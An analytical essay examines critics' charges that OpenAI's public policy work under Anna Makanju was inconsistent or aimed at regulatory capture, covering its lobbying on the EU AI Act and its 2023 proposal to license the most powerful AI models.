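# Criticism of Anna Makanju's policy work at OpenAI: charges of inconsistency and regulatory capture

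## Makanju's role at OpenAI and the two charges against its policy work

Anna Makanju led public policy at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 until August 2024. During those years OpenAI asked governments to regulate AI. Critics charge that the company called for regulation in public while lobbying in private to weaken it. They also charge that the rules it proposed, in particular a requirement that companies get a government licence before developing the largest AI models, would have protected OpenAI and a few other established companies from new competitors.

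Makanju is a lawyer. She spent eight years in the Obama administration, according to the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*, in national security and foreign policy posts and as an adviser to Joe Biden, then vice president. In 2018 she moved to Facebook, where she worked on election interference and content regulation. She later joined OpenAI, and Biden was president throughout her time in charge of its policy.

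### Posts and dates

The dates of Makanju's tenure determine which of OpenAI's positions fall within her time in charge. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that she joined OpenAI in September 2021. Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*, an alumni profile, is consistent with that year and lists her posts in order: head of public policy, vice president of global affairs, and vice president of global impact. The date of her first promotion is uncertain because Agarwal (2024), in *OpenAI Appoints Political Veteran Chris Lehane as Head of Global Policy*, wrote that she had been vice president of global affairs for three years, which would leave no time for the earlier title. The discrepancy matters little here, since policy was her job under both titles.

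At the end of August 2024, Chris Lehane became OpenAI's vice president of global policy, according to Tanna's Reuters article *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*. Lehane is a political strategist who had worked in the Clinton White House and run policy at Airbnb. Agarwal reported that Makanju became vice president of global impact at the same time, with the task of making OpenAI's technology accessible to people around the world. Issie Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Lehane for the publication Transformer, writes more bluntly that Lehane replaced Makanju.

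In March 2026 the chair of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, announced that Makanju would join the foundation in mid-April as Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy. The announcement, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), gives her previous post as vice president of global impact, which confirms the title she took in 2024.

Fourteen months after Makanju left the role, Bovell (2025) still introduced her as vice president of global affairs in *AI Is Moving Faster Than Governments Can Think*, a podcast interview published on 30 October 2025. Anyone who used such pages to date OpenAI's positions would credit her with more than a year of policy that Lehane was running.

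The handover was also more gradual than the August date suggests. Lehane joined the staff in April 2024 as vice president of public works, after consulting for the company for about a year. Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"* (2024) reported that he would work closely with Makanju, who then still led OpenAI's engagement with policymakers.

### Reaching officials before a crisis

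People associate Makanju with a strategy of approaching officials early, demonstrating the models to them, and asking for rules before something went badly wrong. Lapowsky calls this effort, which followed the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, an "educational road show and charm offensive" and credits Makanju with most of it. Makanju guided Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, through a first round of appearances in Washington in 2023, and sat behind him at the Senate hearing that May where he proposed licensing.

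Her interview with Bovell covers the same subject from her point of view. Its chapters deal with OpenAI's global tour, world leaders' reactions to demonstrations of the models, the problem of policymakers who do not use AI, and the reasons for governments to act before a crisis. Presumably, the reasoning is that an official who has never used a language model has to guess what a rule about one would do, and that a legislature that waits for a disaster tends to write its rules in a hurry. Early contact also helps the company, which gets to explain the technology before its critics do.

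Makanju's public remarks mix enthusiasm with warning. She told Stanford Law School that "we have to craft the environment" for AI to turn out well, since nobody can simply expect its effects to be positive. Semafor reported that at a summit in April 2024 she named deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) as one of OpenAI's main concerns. She also warned against overstating the danger, because people who hear that nothing is real may stop believing true things.

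At the same event she said she was "extremely bullish" on governments using AI, because they are the biggest providers of services. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) described the expanding policy team as working both to shape government rules and to win people over to the company's tools. An official who met OpenAI could be both a future regulator and a future customer, which is a fair reason not to take the friendly tone of the meetings at face value.

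Some of the people she met with thought well of her. A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that Makanju was "a straight shooter" who "genuinely cared about AI safety". A former Obama administration official who now works on AI policy said she was trying to get OpenAI an audience and have people see it as a constructive player. Both spoke anonymously, and the first added that he had never worked directly with Lehane, so his remark is weak support for the contrast the article draws throughout between Makanju and Lehane. It is better evidence of Makanju's manner and apparent sincerity. Neither official was commenting on what OpenAI asked for in any particular negotiation.

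OpenAI's global affairs team, which was behind the road show, had three people at the beginning of 2023. Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*, which drew on reporting by the Financial Times, put the team at 35 by June 2024, with plans for 50 by the end of that year. The new staff worked in eight countries, including Belgium, India and Brazil, and some were more conventional lobbyists. OpenAI hired Chan Park from Microsoft in November 2023 to run policy for the United States and Canada, and the former Republican senator Norm Coleman was lobbying for it by March 2024. Some people in the industry complained that generic technology lobbyists were replacing specialists in AI policy. They made this complaint while Makanju was in charge, which suggests that the company's turn to hard-nosed lobbying may have begun before Lehane took over.

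### What each charge claims

The inconsistency charge is that OpenAI asked for regulation in public and worked to weaken it in private. *OpenAI policy plan*, a post on a critic's personal website, argues that OpenAI appears to take the risks seriously and to want regulation, but that years of lobbying and political manoeuvring suggest otherwise.

To prove this charge, a critic must show that OpenAI publicly asked for regulation, that it privately tried to weaken a rule, and that the two really conflict. The public request is easy to show. Even a job advertisement, OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead*, described the company's global affairs team as seeking to "further regulation". The conflict is harder to show, because "regulation" covers many possible laws. A company can consistently ask for licences for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and also argue that a general-purpose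 AI system, one that people can put to many uses its maker did not choose, should not automatically carry the heaviest duties in a law. The critic has to show that OpenAI's public statements covered the rule it was resisting, or that they were so broad that they would have misled an ordinary listener about what the company supported.

The word "private" also matters, because a company that openly opposes a bill resembling something it once asked for may have changed its mind or broken its word, but it has not hidden anything.

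Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers leads to a policy outcome that harms the public interest. Scholars have developed the idea since the 1970s, and though their definitions vary, they broadly agree that industry influence is essential. The outcome may be a law, the way an agency enforces a law, or the design of the agency itself. A critic must show both that the outcome harms the public and that industry influence caused it. A licensing system that reduced the number of AI developers might still serve the public if it prevented serious accidents, and a legislature that adopts a bad rule for its own reasons has not been captured.

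The capture charge against OpenAI concerns the licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* argues from incentives that OpenAI, which seeks profit within limits, can earn it either by constantly improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by having the government reduce the number of firms that enter the market. Licences, safety rules and tests before release all act as barriers to entry.

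This gives OpenAI a motive, but capture depends on outcomes, and Congress had passed no licensing law by the time Makanju left the policy post. So the critics' accusation rests on a prediction that the licensing agency OpenAI proposed would have been captured, and the strength of that prediction depends on the details of the proposal.

Makanju has answered the argument about motive. She told the Financial Times in June 2024, in remarks that Computing reproduced, that OpenAI was not out to "quash regulations" because "we don't have a goal of maximising profit". She said the goal was for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability, to benefit all of humanity. If true, this removes the premise of Econlib's argument. But both charges could still hold, because a company with excellent intentions can still obtain a rule that keeps competitors out, and it can weaken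 one particular rule without wishing to quash regulation in general. The claim about profit also became harder to sustain in December 2024, when, as Lapowsky recounts, OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

The two charges are in some tension, which critics sometimes overlook. One is that OpenAI wanted less regulation than it claimed to want, and the other is that it wanted a good deal of regulation that suited it. They could both be true if OpenAI resisted duties on products it already sold and favoured hurdles for models that others had yet to build. But each charge needs its own evidence, because a document in which OpenAI asks for lighter duties on its own products doesn't show whether requiring a licence would have kept start-ups out.

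Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, has made an argument that connects the two charges. She is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that advocates AI regulation. In AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she argues that public fear of AI has made it untenable for technology companies to oppose every rule, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". On this view, asking for regulation and softening it are parts of the same effort to shape the rules. Kak was talking about the chief executives of AI companies in general, and whether her argument fits OpenAI between 2021 and 2024 depends on what the company asked for.

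### Where ordinary lobbying ends

Both charges go beyond the fact that OpenAI lobbied. Lobbying is legal, American law requires companies to disclose much of it, and lawmakers often invite it. OpenAI disclosed $340,000 of federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, when Meta spent $7.6 million. Governments also sought contact with OpenAI. David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, said in the interview reported by Computing that senior people would ask for a conversation when ChatGPT already had 100 million users and "there was nobody who could pick up the phone".

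In Semafor's *Debatable*, Nathan Leamer of the advocacy group Build American AI argues that such contact also improves the rules. He says that the people who build the models understand them in the most detail, and that a regulator who keeps them at a distance will write rules that are obsolete by the time they take effect. Leamer has a stake in this, since his group has ties to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry. His point about expertise is still reasonable, but it is a reason to listen to companies, not to adopt the rules they prefer.

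A list of meetings or a spending figure proves neither charge. For example, *Computing* reports that OpenAI argued against classing some of its models as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act. On its own, this shows only that a company argued its case. It would begin to support the inconsistency charge only if it conflicted with what OpenAI was telling the public about the same kind of rule, and the capture charge only if the resulting law harmed the public because of OpenAI's influence.

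### Three grades of responsibility

A valid charge against OpenAI may not apply to Makanju, because she worked under a chief executive who made many of the company's best-known statements himself, and she stopped running policy more than two years ago. Her responsibility falls into three levels.

She is most directly responsible for what she said or signed, including her remark about not wanting to "quash regulations" and her comments on deepfakes and on government use of AI. A critic can test these statements against the record without inferring anything about her role.

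As its leader, Makanju is responsible for what the policy team did between September 2021 and August 2024. That includes the 2022 White Paper, a seven-page document on the draft AI Act that OpenAI sent to EU officials that September, and the preparation for Altman's appearances before Congress. Global affairs had only three people at the start of 2023, so it is hard to believe she didn't know about a formal submission to the EU a few months earlier. By mid-2024 it had 35 people in eight countries, and she could more easily have missed the details of a particular briefing. She helped Altman through his appearances before Congress, but the fact that she sat behind him is not evidence that the licensing proposal was her idea.

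Makanju bears the least responsibility for what OpenAI did after August 2024, and a critic needs separate evidence that she took part in it. Axios (2025) reported in an interview with Lehane that by March 2025 the top AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to emphasizing growth and competition with China. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) describes his later approach to state laws, also from this period, as getting large states to adopt similar rules. Agarwal wrote that Makanju would keep working closely with Lehane on policy and remain a key liaison with governments. That makes some involvement plausible, but a liaison does not necessarily decide what the company will support. Political spending by OpenAI's executives is even further removed from her role. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* treats support for Leading the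 Future by the company's president, Greg Brockman, as a personal matter.

Responsibility for OpenAI's policy work is hardest to assign from April to August 2024, because Makanju still led policy and Lehane was already on the staff. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, before Lehane officially took over the policy role. That statement distances Lehane from the decision and places the start of the opposition in the period when Makanju led policy.

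## Did OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act contradict its public calls for regulation?

The best-documented evidence for the inconsistency charge comes from the European Union. Its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and imposes its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. TIME correspondent Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's documents on its dealings with OpenAI through freedom of information requests, and reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken significant parts of the Act. Perrigo contrasted this lobbying with Altman's repeated calls for global AI regulation during his tour of world capitals that spring.

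The documents cover three contacts. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record, the employees were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default. In September 2022, OpenAI sent the White Paper to officials at the Commission and at the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate EU laws. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to officials. An OpenAI employee told them that "learning by operating", or releasing a model and adjusting it as the public uses it, was very important.

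Perrigo's account of the March meeting doesn't show OpenAI asking for a change in the law. The June meeting isn't much better evidence, because a Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff never said what kind of regulation they wanted. The charge therefore depends mostly on the White Paper, which TIME published in full.

### What OpenAI asked for in the White Paper

OpenAI applauded the EU for attempting a comprehensive AI law and wrote that AI needs oversight "beyond industry alone". It then asked for changes to four parts of the draft.

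OpenAI's most important request concerned general-purpose systems such as GPT-3. A draft that France put forward in the Council in June 2022 would have exempted a company that made such a system from the new duties if its instructions explicitly ruled out high-risk uses. The company would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not studying misuse, since those that did would find reasons to expect it. It proposed replacing that condition with a requirement that companies seeking the exemption also assess the possibility of misuse periodically and take reasonable measures against it.

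The objection is a good one, but the replacement also suited OpenAI, which described its existing precautions as "industry-leading". Under OpenAI's proposed wording, a company that knew people were misusing its model could keep its exemption as long as its countermeasures were reasonable. The proposal did not assign anyone to check them.

OpenAI most clearly sought a lighter duty for its own products when it opposed an amendment from two committees of the European Parliament. The amendment would have made a system high-risk if it generated text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or realistic fake audio or video of existing people. GPT-3 could write such text, so the amendment would probably have made it high-risk however people used it. OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop the amendment and rely on Article 52 of the draft, which required companies to disclose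 AI-generated content.

The request about safety updates is harder to call a weakening. The draft required a new conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after every "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted to exempt changes that reduced risk and that nobody could reasonably expect to harm people's health, safety or rights. If harm did appear, the company would have to undo the change and get a new assessment before trying again. Delaying a fix for hate speech, OpenAI's example, would not protect anyone. But the proposal would let companies decide for themselves which changes counted as safety fixes. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that, as a maker of general-purpose systems, it might not be subject to the assessments.

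Finally, OpenAI wanted to narrow the high-risk categories for education and employment to uses with "a material impact" on a person's opportunities. This would exclude uses such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions for a person to edit. OpenAI agreed that systems that make hiring decisions, or serve as a primary input to them, should be high-risk, and its proposed wording kept the screening of applications on the list.

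OpenAI supported a faster procedure for adding new uses to the high-risk list, which would have made the Act stricter, but it also welcomed a proposal to let the Commission remove uses from the list. Perrigo's article doesn't mention OpenAI's support for the faster procedure.

### What the enacted law contains

Perrigo wrote that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text" of the Act. But the text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 was only its position for negotiations with the Council, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *European Parliament Adopts Its Negotiating Position on the EU AI Act* (2023) explains. Finding out what OpenAI got requires comparing its requests with the law adopted in 2024.

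The enacted law does not class general-purpose models as high-risk, according to *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI* from Callaghan Innovation, New Zealand's innovation agency. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) lists the duties that the law does place on their makers: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Makers of models that pose "systemic risks", a category that the primer ties to training with 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. OpenAI got the classification it wanted, but it did not get an exemption for ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions.

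OpenAI's lobbying was more successful on AI-generated content that could pass as human-made. The enacted list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment and law enforcement, but not generated content as such. The Act instead requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label manipulated images, audio and video, which is close to what OpenAI proposed.

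A tool that drafts job descriptions illustrates how the employment rules changed. A recruiter enters some facts about a vacancy, the tool writes a description, and the recruiter edits and posts it. One of OpenAI's customers was already using GPT-3 in roughly this way in 2022.

The Commission's first draft listed AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, "notably for advertising vacancies". A tool that writes job descriptions could well have been covered, even though it never evaluates applicants, because a job description is part of a vacancy advertisement. OpenAI's wording dropped the phrase about advertising and covered only systems that make decisions about people's suitability for employment. Under that wording, the tool would not have been on the high-risk list, and its maker would not have had to file anything.

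The enacted wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, covers systems used for recruitment, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", filter applications and evaluate candidates. The tool writes advertisements rather than choosing who sees them, so it probably falls outside the list. The words "in particular" leave some doubt, because they introduce examples rather than a complete definition.

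If the tool did fall within the list, its maker could seek an exemption under Article 6(3) of the enacted law (European Commission, *Article 6*), which covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm and meet at least one of four conditions. Two of the conditions might fit here: the system performs "a narrow procedural task", or it improves the result of a completed human activity. A tool that polishes a recruiter's own draft meets the second condition more easily than one that writes from scratch. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The maker must also document its reasoning and register the system, although Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that an amendment, the AI Omnibus, would simplify registration.

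The European Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 supports the same conclusion. In one of its employment examples, the Commission places a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements outside the high-risk category because the tool's purpose is not to recruit or select anyone. The same reasoning should cover most tools that draft the advertisements.

OpenAI got the result it wanted in this example, but the European Commission accepted only part of its argument. OpenAI had stressed that a person reviews and finalises the description. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a company cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter can override every ranking.

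Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that an exemption added after the White Paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", because it covered systems that merely aid human decisions. He was commenting on the 2023 text. As the Commission interprets it, the enacted exemption is narrower, and many systems that only aid a human decision remain high-risk.

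### Testing the charge premise by premise

Set out as an argument, the inconsistency charge has four premises:

1. OpenAI publicly called for rules on AI.
2. It privately asked officials for weaker rules.
3. The public call and the private request concerned the same systems.
4. It made them in the same period.

Altman's speeches and testimony establish the first premise. The White Paper, which OpenAI had not published, establishes the second, at least for general-purpose systems and content that appears human-made. The other two premises need more care.

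The White Paper discussed GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, while Altman's licensing proposal to the Senate concerned the most powerful AI systems, so OpenAI could make both requests without contradicting itself.

This defence is incomplete, and the third premise is partly true. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about "all our general purpose AI systems" becoming high-risk by default, and the exemption it drafted had no capability threshold, so a much more powerful successor to GPT-3 could also have used it. Altman's calls for global regulation on his tour were also broad, and a listener would not have guessed that he meant only future models.

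The fourth is the weakest, because OpenAI sent the White Paper two months before it launched ChatGPT, while its best-known calls for regulation came in the spring of 2023. A critic would need a public statement from 2021 or 2022 in which OpenAI asked for strict duties on systems like GPT-3, and Perrigo cites none. The White Paper did support regulation in 2022, but OpenAI expressed that support to the officials it was lobbying and qualified it in the same document.

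In May 2023, the same month he called for AI regulation in his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* also quotes him calling the draft "overregulating" and saying he had heard that it was "going to get pulled back". Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, but he did not withdraw his criticism of the draft.

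These remarks satisfy the fourth premise, but they were public, so anyone following the tour could learn that its main speaker disliked the most comprehensive AI law then under negotiation. OpenAI's documented lobbying for weaker rules was private, but it came before the famous speeches. Neither the remarks nor the lobbying meets all four premises.

Critics can still fairly call OpenAI's public message incomplete, which is a less serious fault than contradicting it in private. Altman's audiences in 2023 did not know that the company had spent part of the previous year asking for lighter duties on its own products, and many would have wanted to know.

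### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Two specialists who reviewed the White Paper for Perrigo objected to more than its timing. One of them, Sarah Chander, then a senior policy adviser at European Digital Rights, said that OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI "to mask their financial interest" in weaker regulation. OpenAI did have a financial interest, since high-risk duties would have cost it money. But the White Paper alone cannot show that its arguments were meant to hide that interest, and the argument about penalising companies that look for misuse would be just as good if someone with nothing to gain had made it.

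Leufer summarised OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that the company boasts about its safety practices but refuses to have them made a legal minimum. His criticism is mostly fair to the section on human-seeming content, where OpenAI described its safeguards at length and then opposed the heavier category. It is less fair to the section on general-purpose systems, where OpenAI offered to have two of its practices, periodic assessment and mitigation, written into the law. However, OpenAI offered them in exchange for an exemption, while a legal minimum would have bound every company without giving anything in return.

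An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had sent its comments "at the request of policymakers in the E.U." and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then. The request is plausible, since the Commission's record of the June meeting notes that OpenAI wanted to know how it could help, and Perrigo's source complained that the company had not explained what good regulation would look like. If policymakers did ask for the White Paper, sending it was an ordinary part of lawmaking, but the advice in it could still have contradicted OpenAI's public message.

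The spokesperson's second point might imply that OpenAI had changed its 2022 position. This reading has some support, because the company told Perrigo that it backed the late addition of "foundation models", a category for powerful general-purpose models that came with duties such as risk assessments. Those duties were lighter than those for high-risk systems, so the change was at most partial.

Perrigo's article does not name Makanju, and the White Paper does not name an author. She is linked to the paper because she led the policy team at the time. She has no reply to the article on record and does not appear to have commented publicly on the Act.

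### Did OpenAI change the law?

"They got what they asked for," Chander told Perrigo. Even where this is true, OpenAI's request may not have been the cause. Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for the same basic approach, with the heaviest duties on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use and not on the makers of general-purpose systems. The US government pushed in the same direction. In a paper that Open Future, a European think tank, published as *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), American officials argued that it would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible for all such makers to meet the Act's risk-management duties. Seven pages from OpenAI's then tiny policy team are unlikely to have had more influence than all of this lobbying.

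Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, as were 66 per cent of those held by members of Parliament. Industry influence is therefore likely, but these figures don't show how much of it was OpenAI's.

Lawmakers did not simply give way after September 2022. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI, but slowly* (2023) describes proposals from the Parliament's lead negotiators, still under consideration in March 2023, to make providers of general-purpose AI document the risks they could not remove and check their training data for bias. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT, which had been released in the meantime, surprised EU legislators and gave them a reason to write rules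 for general-purpose models, which the first draft had lacked.

The final Act also resembles what other groups wanted. Mozilla's *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI* (2022) argued that the original developers should share responsibility with those who adapt their systems to high-risk uses. The Act gives duties to both, which is closer to Mozilla's position than to an exemption for the developers.

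The best textual evidence for OpenAI's influence is Article 6(3), which refers to systems "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". In its White Paper, OpenAI had asked for a focus on uses with a "material impact". The resemblance is suggestive, but "material" is a common legal term. To show that the Act's wording came from the White Paper, a critic would need a record of an official adopting OpenAI's wording.

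### OpenAI and EU rules since 2024

OpenAI published its primer on the Act on 30 July 2024, in the last weeks of Makanju's time in charge of policy, and pledged to comply. It had not stopped lobbying, though: its Irish subsidiary had registered in April 2024 that it was seeking "competitive" AI regulation in Germany and Europe, according to *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (2024) in the German parliament's Lobbyregister.

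The main test of the pledge came with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show they meet the Act's requirements. By then, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration, according to Meyer (2025) in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, and describes itself as the first American AI developer to have done so. Signing was voluntary, so OpenAI would have had little reason to do it if it wanted no duties on its general-purpose models.

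At the same time, OpenAI asked for simpler rules. In April 2025, Lehane called on the EU to "reset and rethink" its approach to regulating AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs* reports that, in the plan he was introducing, OpenAI complained of about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators. heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU* adds that OpenAI still supported the AI Act itself. When OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign the code, it asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses.

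The requests continued in 2026. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026) proposed a one-year effort to align definitions and thresholds across the EU's digital laws, and a "high bar" for new legislation. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) endorsed a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, and asked for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". The company's support for labelling is consistent with the White Paper, where it had preferred disclosure to high-risk status.

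In September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory national safety rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A critic could object to a company wanting more rules in Washington and simpler ones in Brussels, but OpenAI made both requests openly, and the EU had a comprehensive AI law while the United States did not. OpenAI signed the code and made its 2025 and 2026 requests after Makanju had handed policy to Lehane, who signed the foreword to the 2026 blueprint.

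## Would OpenAI's licensing proposal have favoured established companies?

The United States had no general AI law for OpenAI to soften, and critics in Washington complained that the company wanted too much regulation. They said the licences it proposed in May 2023 would be so hard to get that only a few large developers could build the most capable models.

### What OpenAI proposed

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, with Makanju sitting behind him. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also testified (Hendrix, 2023). Altman proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

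He also wanted companies to test models before releasing them, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* reports that he called for independent audits too, and describes the licence as one for developing large models. Under such a licence, a company would need permission before it had a product to show investors, which is harder on a newcomer than a check before release.

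Six days later Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published a related plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, test it against safety standards, and restrict how widely the developer could deploy the result. Companies could first adopt parts of the plan voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it.

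Companies and open-source projects could develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". (Anyone can download and modify an open-source model.) OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold, but it evidently considered its own products to be below it, because it compared the risks of "today's systems" to those of other internet technologies. Altman's testimony about "the most powerful" systems may have implied a lower threshold.

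*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper with OpenAI staff among its co-authors, also considered licences for frontier models.

The acknowledgments of the superintelligence post name Makanju and five other people, which connects her to the proposal more closely than her seat at the hearing does. She presumably read a draft or contributed ideas, though nothing indicates which passages she influenced or whether she agreed with all of them.

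### How a licence can keep competitors out

A licence can protect established companies because much of its cost is fixed. An applicant has to pay for lawyers, auditors, documentation and security however many customers it has.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a licence costs $20 million a year. A large developer spends $2 billion a year on its models and a small one spends $50 million. If every developer needs a licence, the licence adds 1 per cent to the large developer's costs and 40 per cent to the small one's.

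If the law exempts developers that spend less than $100 million a year, only the large developer pays its 1 per cent, so the rule slightly favours the small one.

If the small developer raises $110 million for a more capable model, it needs a licence, which adds 18 per cent to its costs. If the agency also takes six months to decide, and the developer spends $4 million a month on staff and rented computers while it waits, the total rises to 40 per cent, the same burden as with no exemption. Waiting might cost the large developer more in dollars, but it can sell its older models in the meantime. The small developer could avoid the licence and the delay by keeping its budget at $99 million, so the threshold gives it a reason not to compete with the largest companies.

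The fixed cost matters less as models become more expensive. A $20 million licence would add only 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model. An economist at a US think tank, interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), said that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" once a training run costs $1 billion or more. However, OpenAI wrote in its own post that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year and that the number of developers is growing rapidly. If the same capability keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold will apply to smaller and smaller companies unless someone keeps raising it.

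An exemption does little to limit companies' influence over the standard itself. *Altman's Moat*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that if a government adopted OpenAI's internal standards as law, OpenAI would have nothing to change, while competitors that build AI differently might find their methods declared unsafe. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their own standards made law, since this would force competitors "to be operating at that level" without the large companies having to spend more themselves. OpenAI's plan allowed for this, because if leading companies voluntarily adopt safety practices before governments legislate, those practices are the obvious starting point for the law.

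### The critics and their interests

In September 2023, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had an audience in Los Angeles shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*. He told them about Tropos Networks, a company his firm had backed that hoped to supply cities with free wi-fi. He said Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to get the Pennsylvania legislature to pass bills that protected them from this competition.

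Gurley's complaint about AI mainly concerned open source. He thought incumbents were spreading a negative message about open models "because they know it's their biggest threat". Sutskever's remarks that March had lent this claim some support. Explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed, he said that releasing very powerful models openly would be unwise, but also that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He was not asking for limits on anyone else's models, but OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety argument both favoured closed models.

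An agency would also probably be reluctant to license an open model above the threshold, because it could not recall the model once thousands of people had downloaded it. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the agency can order the company to switch it off. Altman's testimony did not address this difference.

Gurley's and Marc Andreessen's firms both invest in start-ups. Andreessen warned in June 2023 of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Mollman points out that venture capitalists may gain if their AI start-ups can challenge the leaders. Gurley and Andreessen both praised the open model Llama 2, which came from Meta, an established company.

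Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, object to rents, meaning profits that a company earns because a rule keeps rivals away. They think such profits reduce total wealth, while what OpenAI earns by being first or by partnering with Apple increases it. In their view, the cost of computing already makes entry difficult, and regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". The exemption for less capable models, which they do not mention, makes this claim much weaker. Crombie co-founded a start-up after working on AI at Microsoft, and Nicastro worked for two organisations that favour free markets.

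The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected to the exemption itself. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, she read it as a demand that governments stop treating AI as a product, with no audits of how companies document their work and no checks that they hire qualified staff. She thought the heavier rules above the threshold would also help OpenAI, by burdening anyone who came close to its capabilities. She denied that the exemption was a favour to small companies, arguing that regulation often strengthens an industry.

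Bryson had no obvious commercial stake and, unlike the investors, noticed that the exemption covered OpenAI's existing products as well as those of start-ups. But she read too much into it. OpenAI wanted to spare these models "the kind of regulation we describe here", which leaves ordinary product law in place, and it wanted to license models, not professional staff.

Some politicians shared her concern about present-day products. Newman, Miller and Hughes (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* that sceptics saw Altman's tour as a smokescreen for harms such as price-fixing and invasions of privacy.

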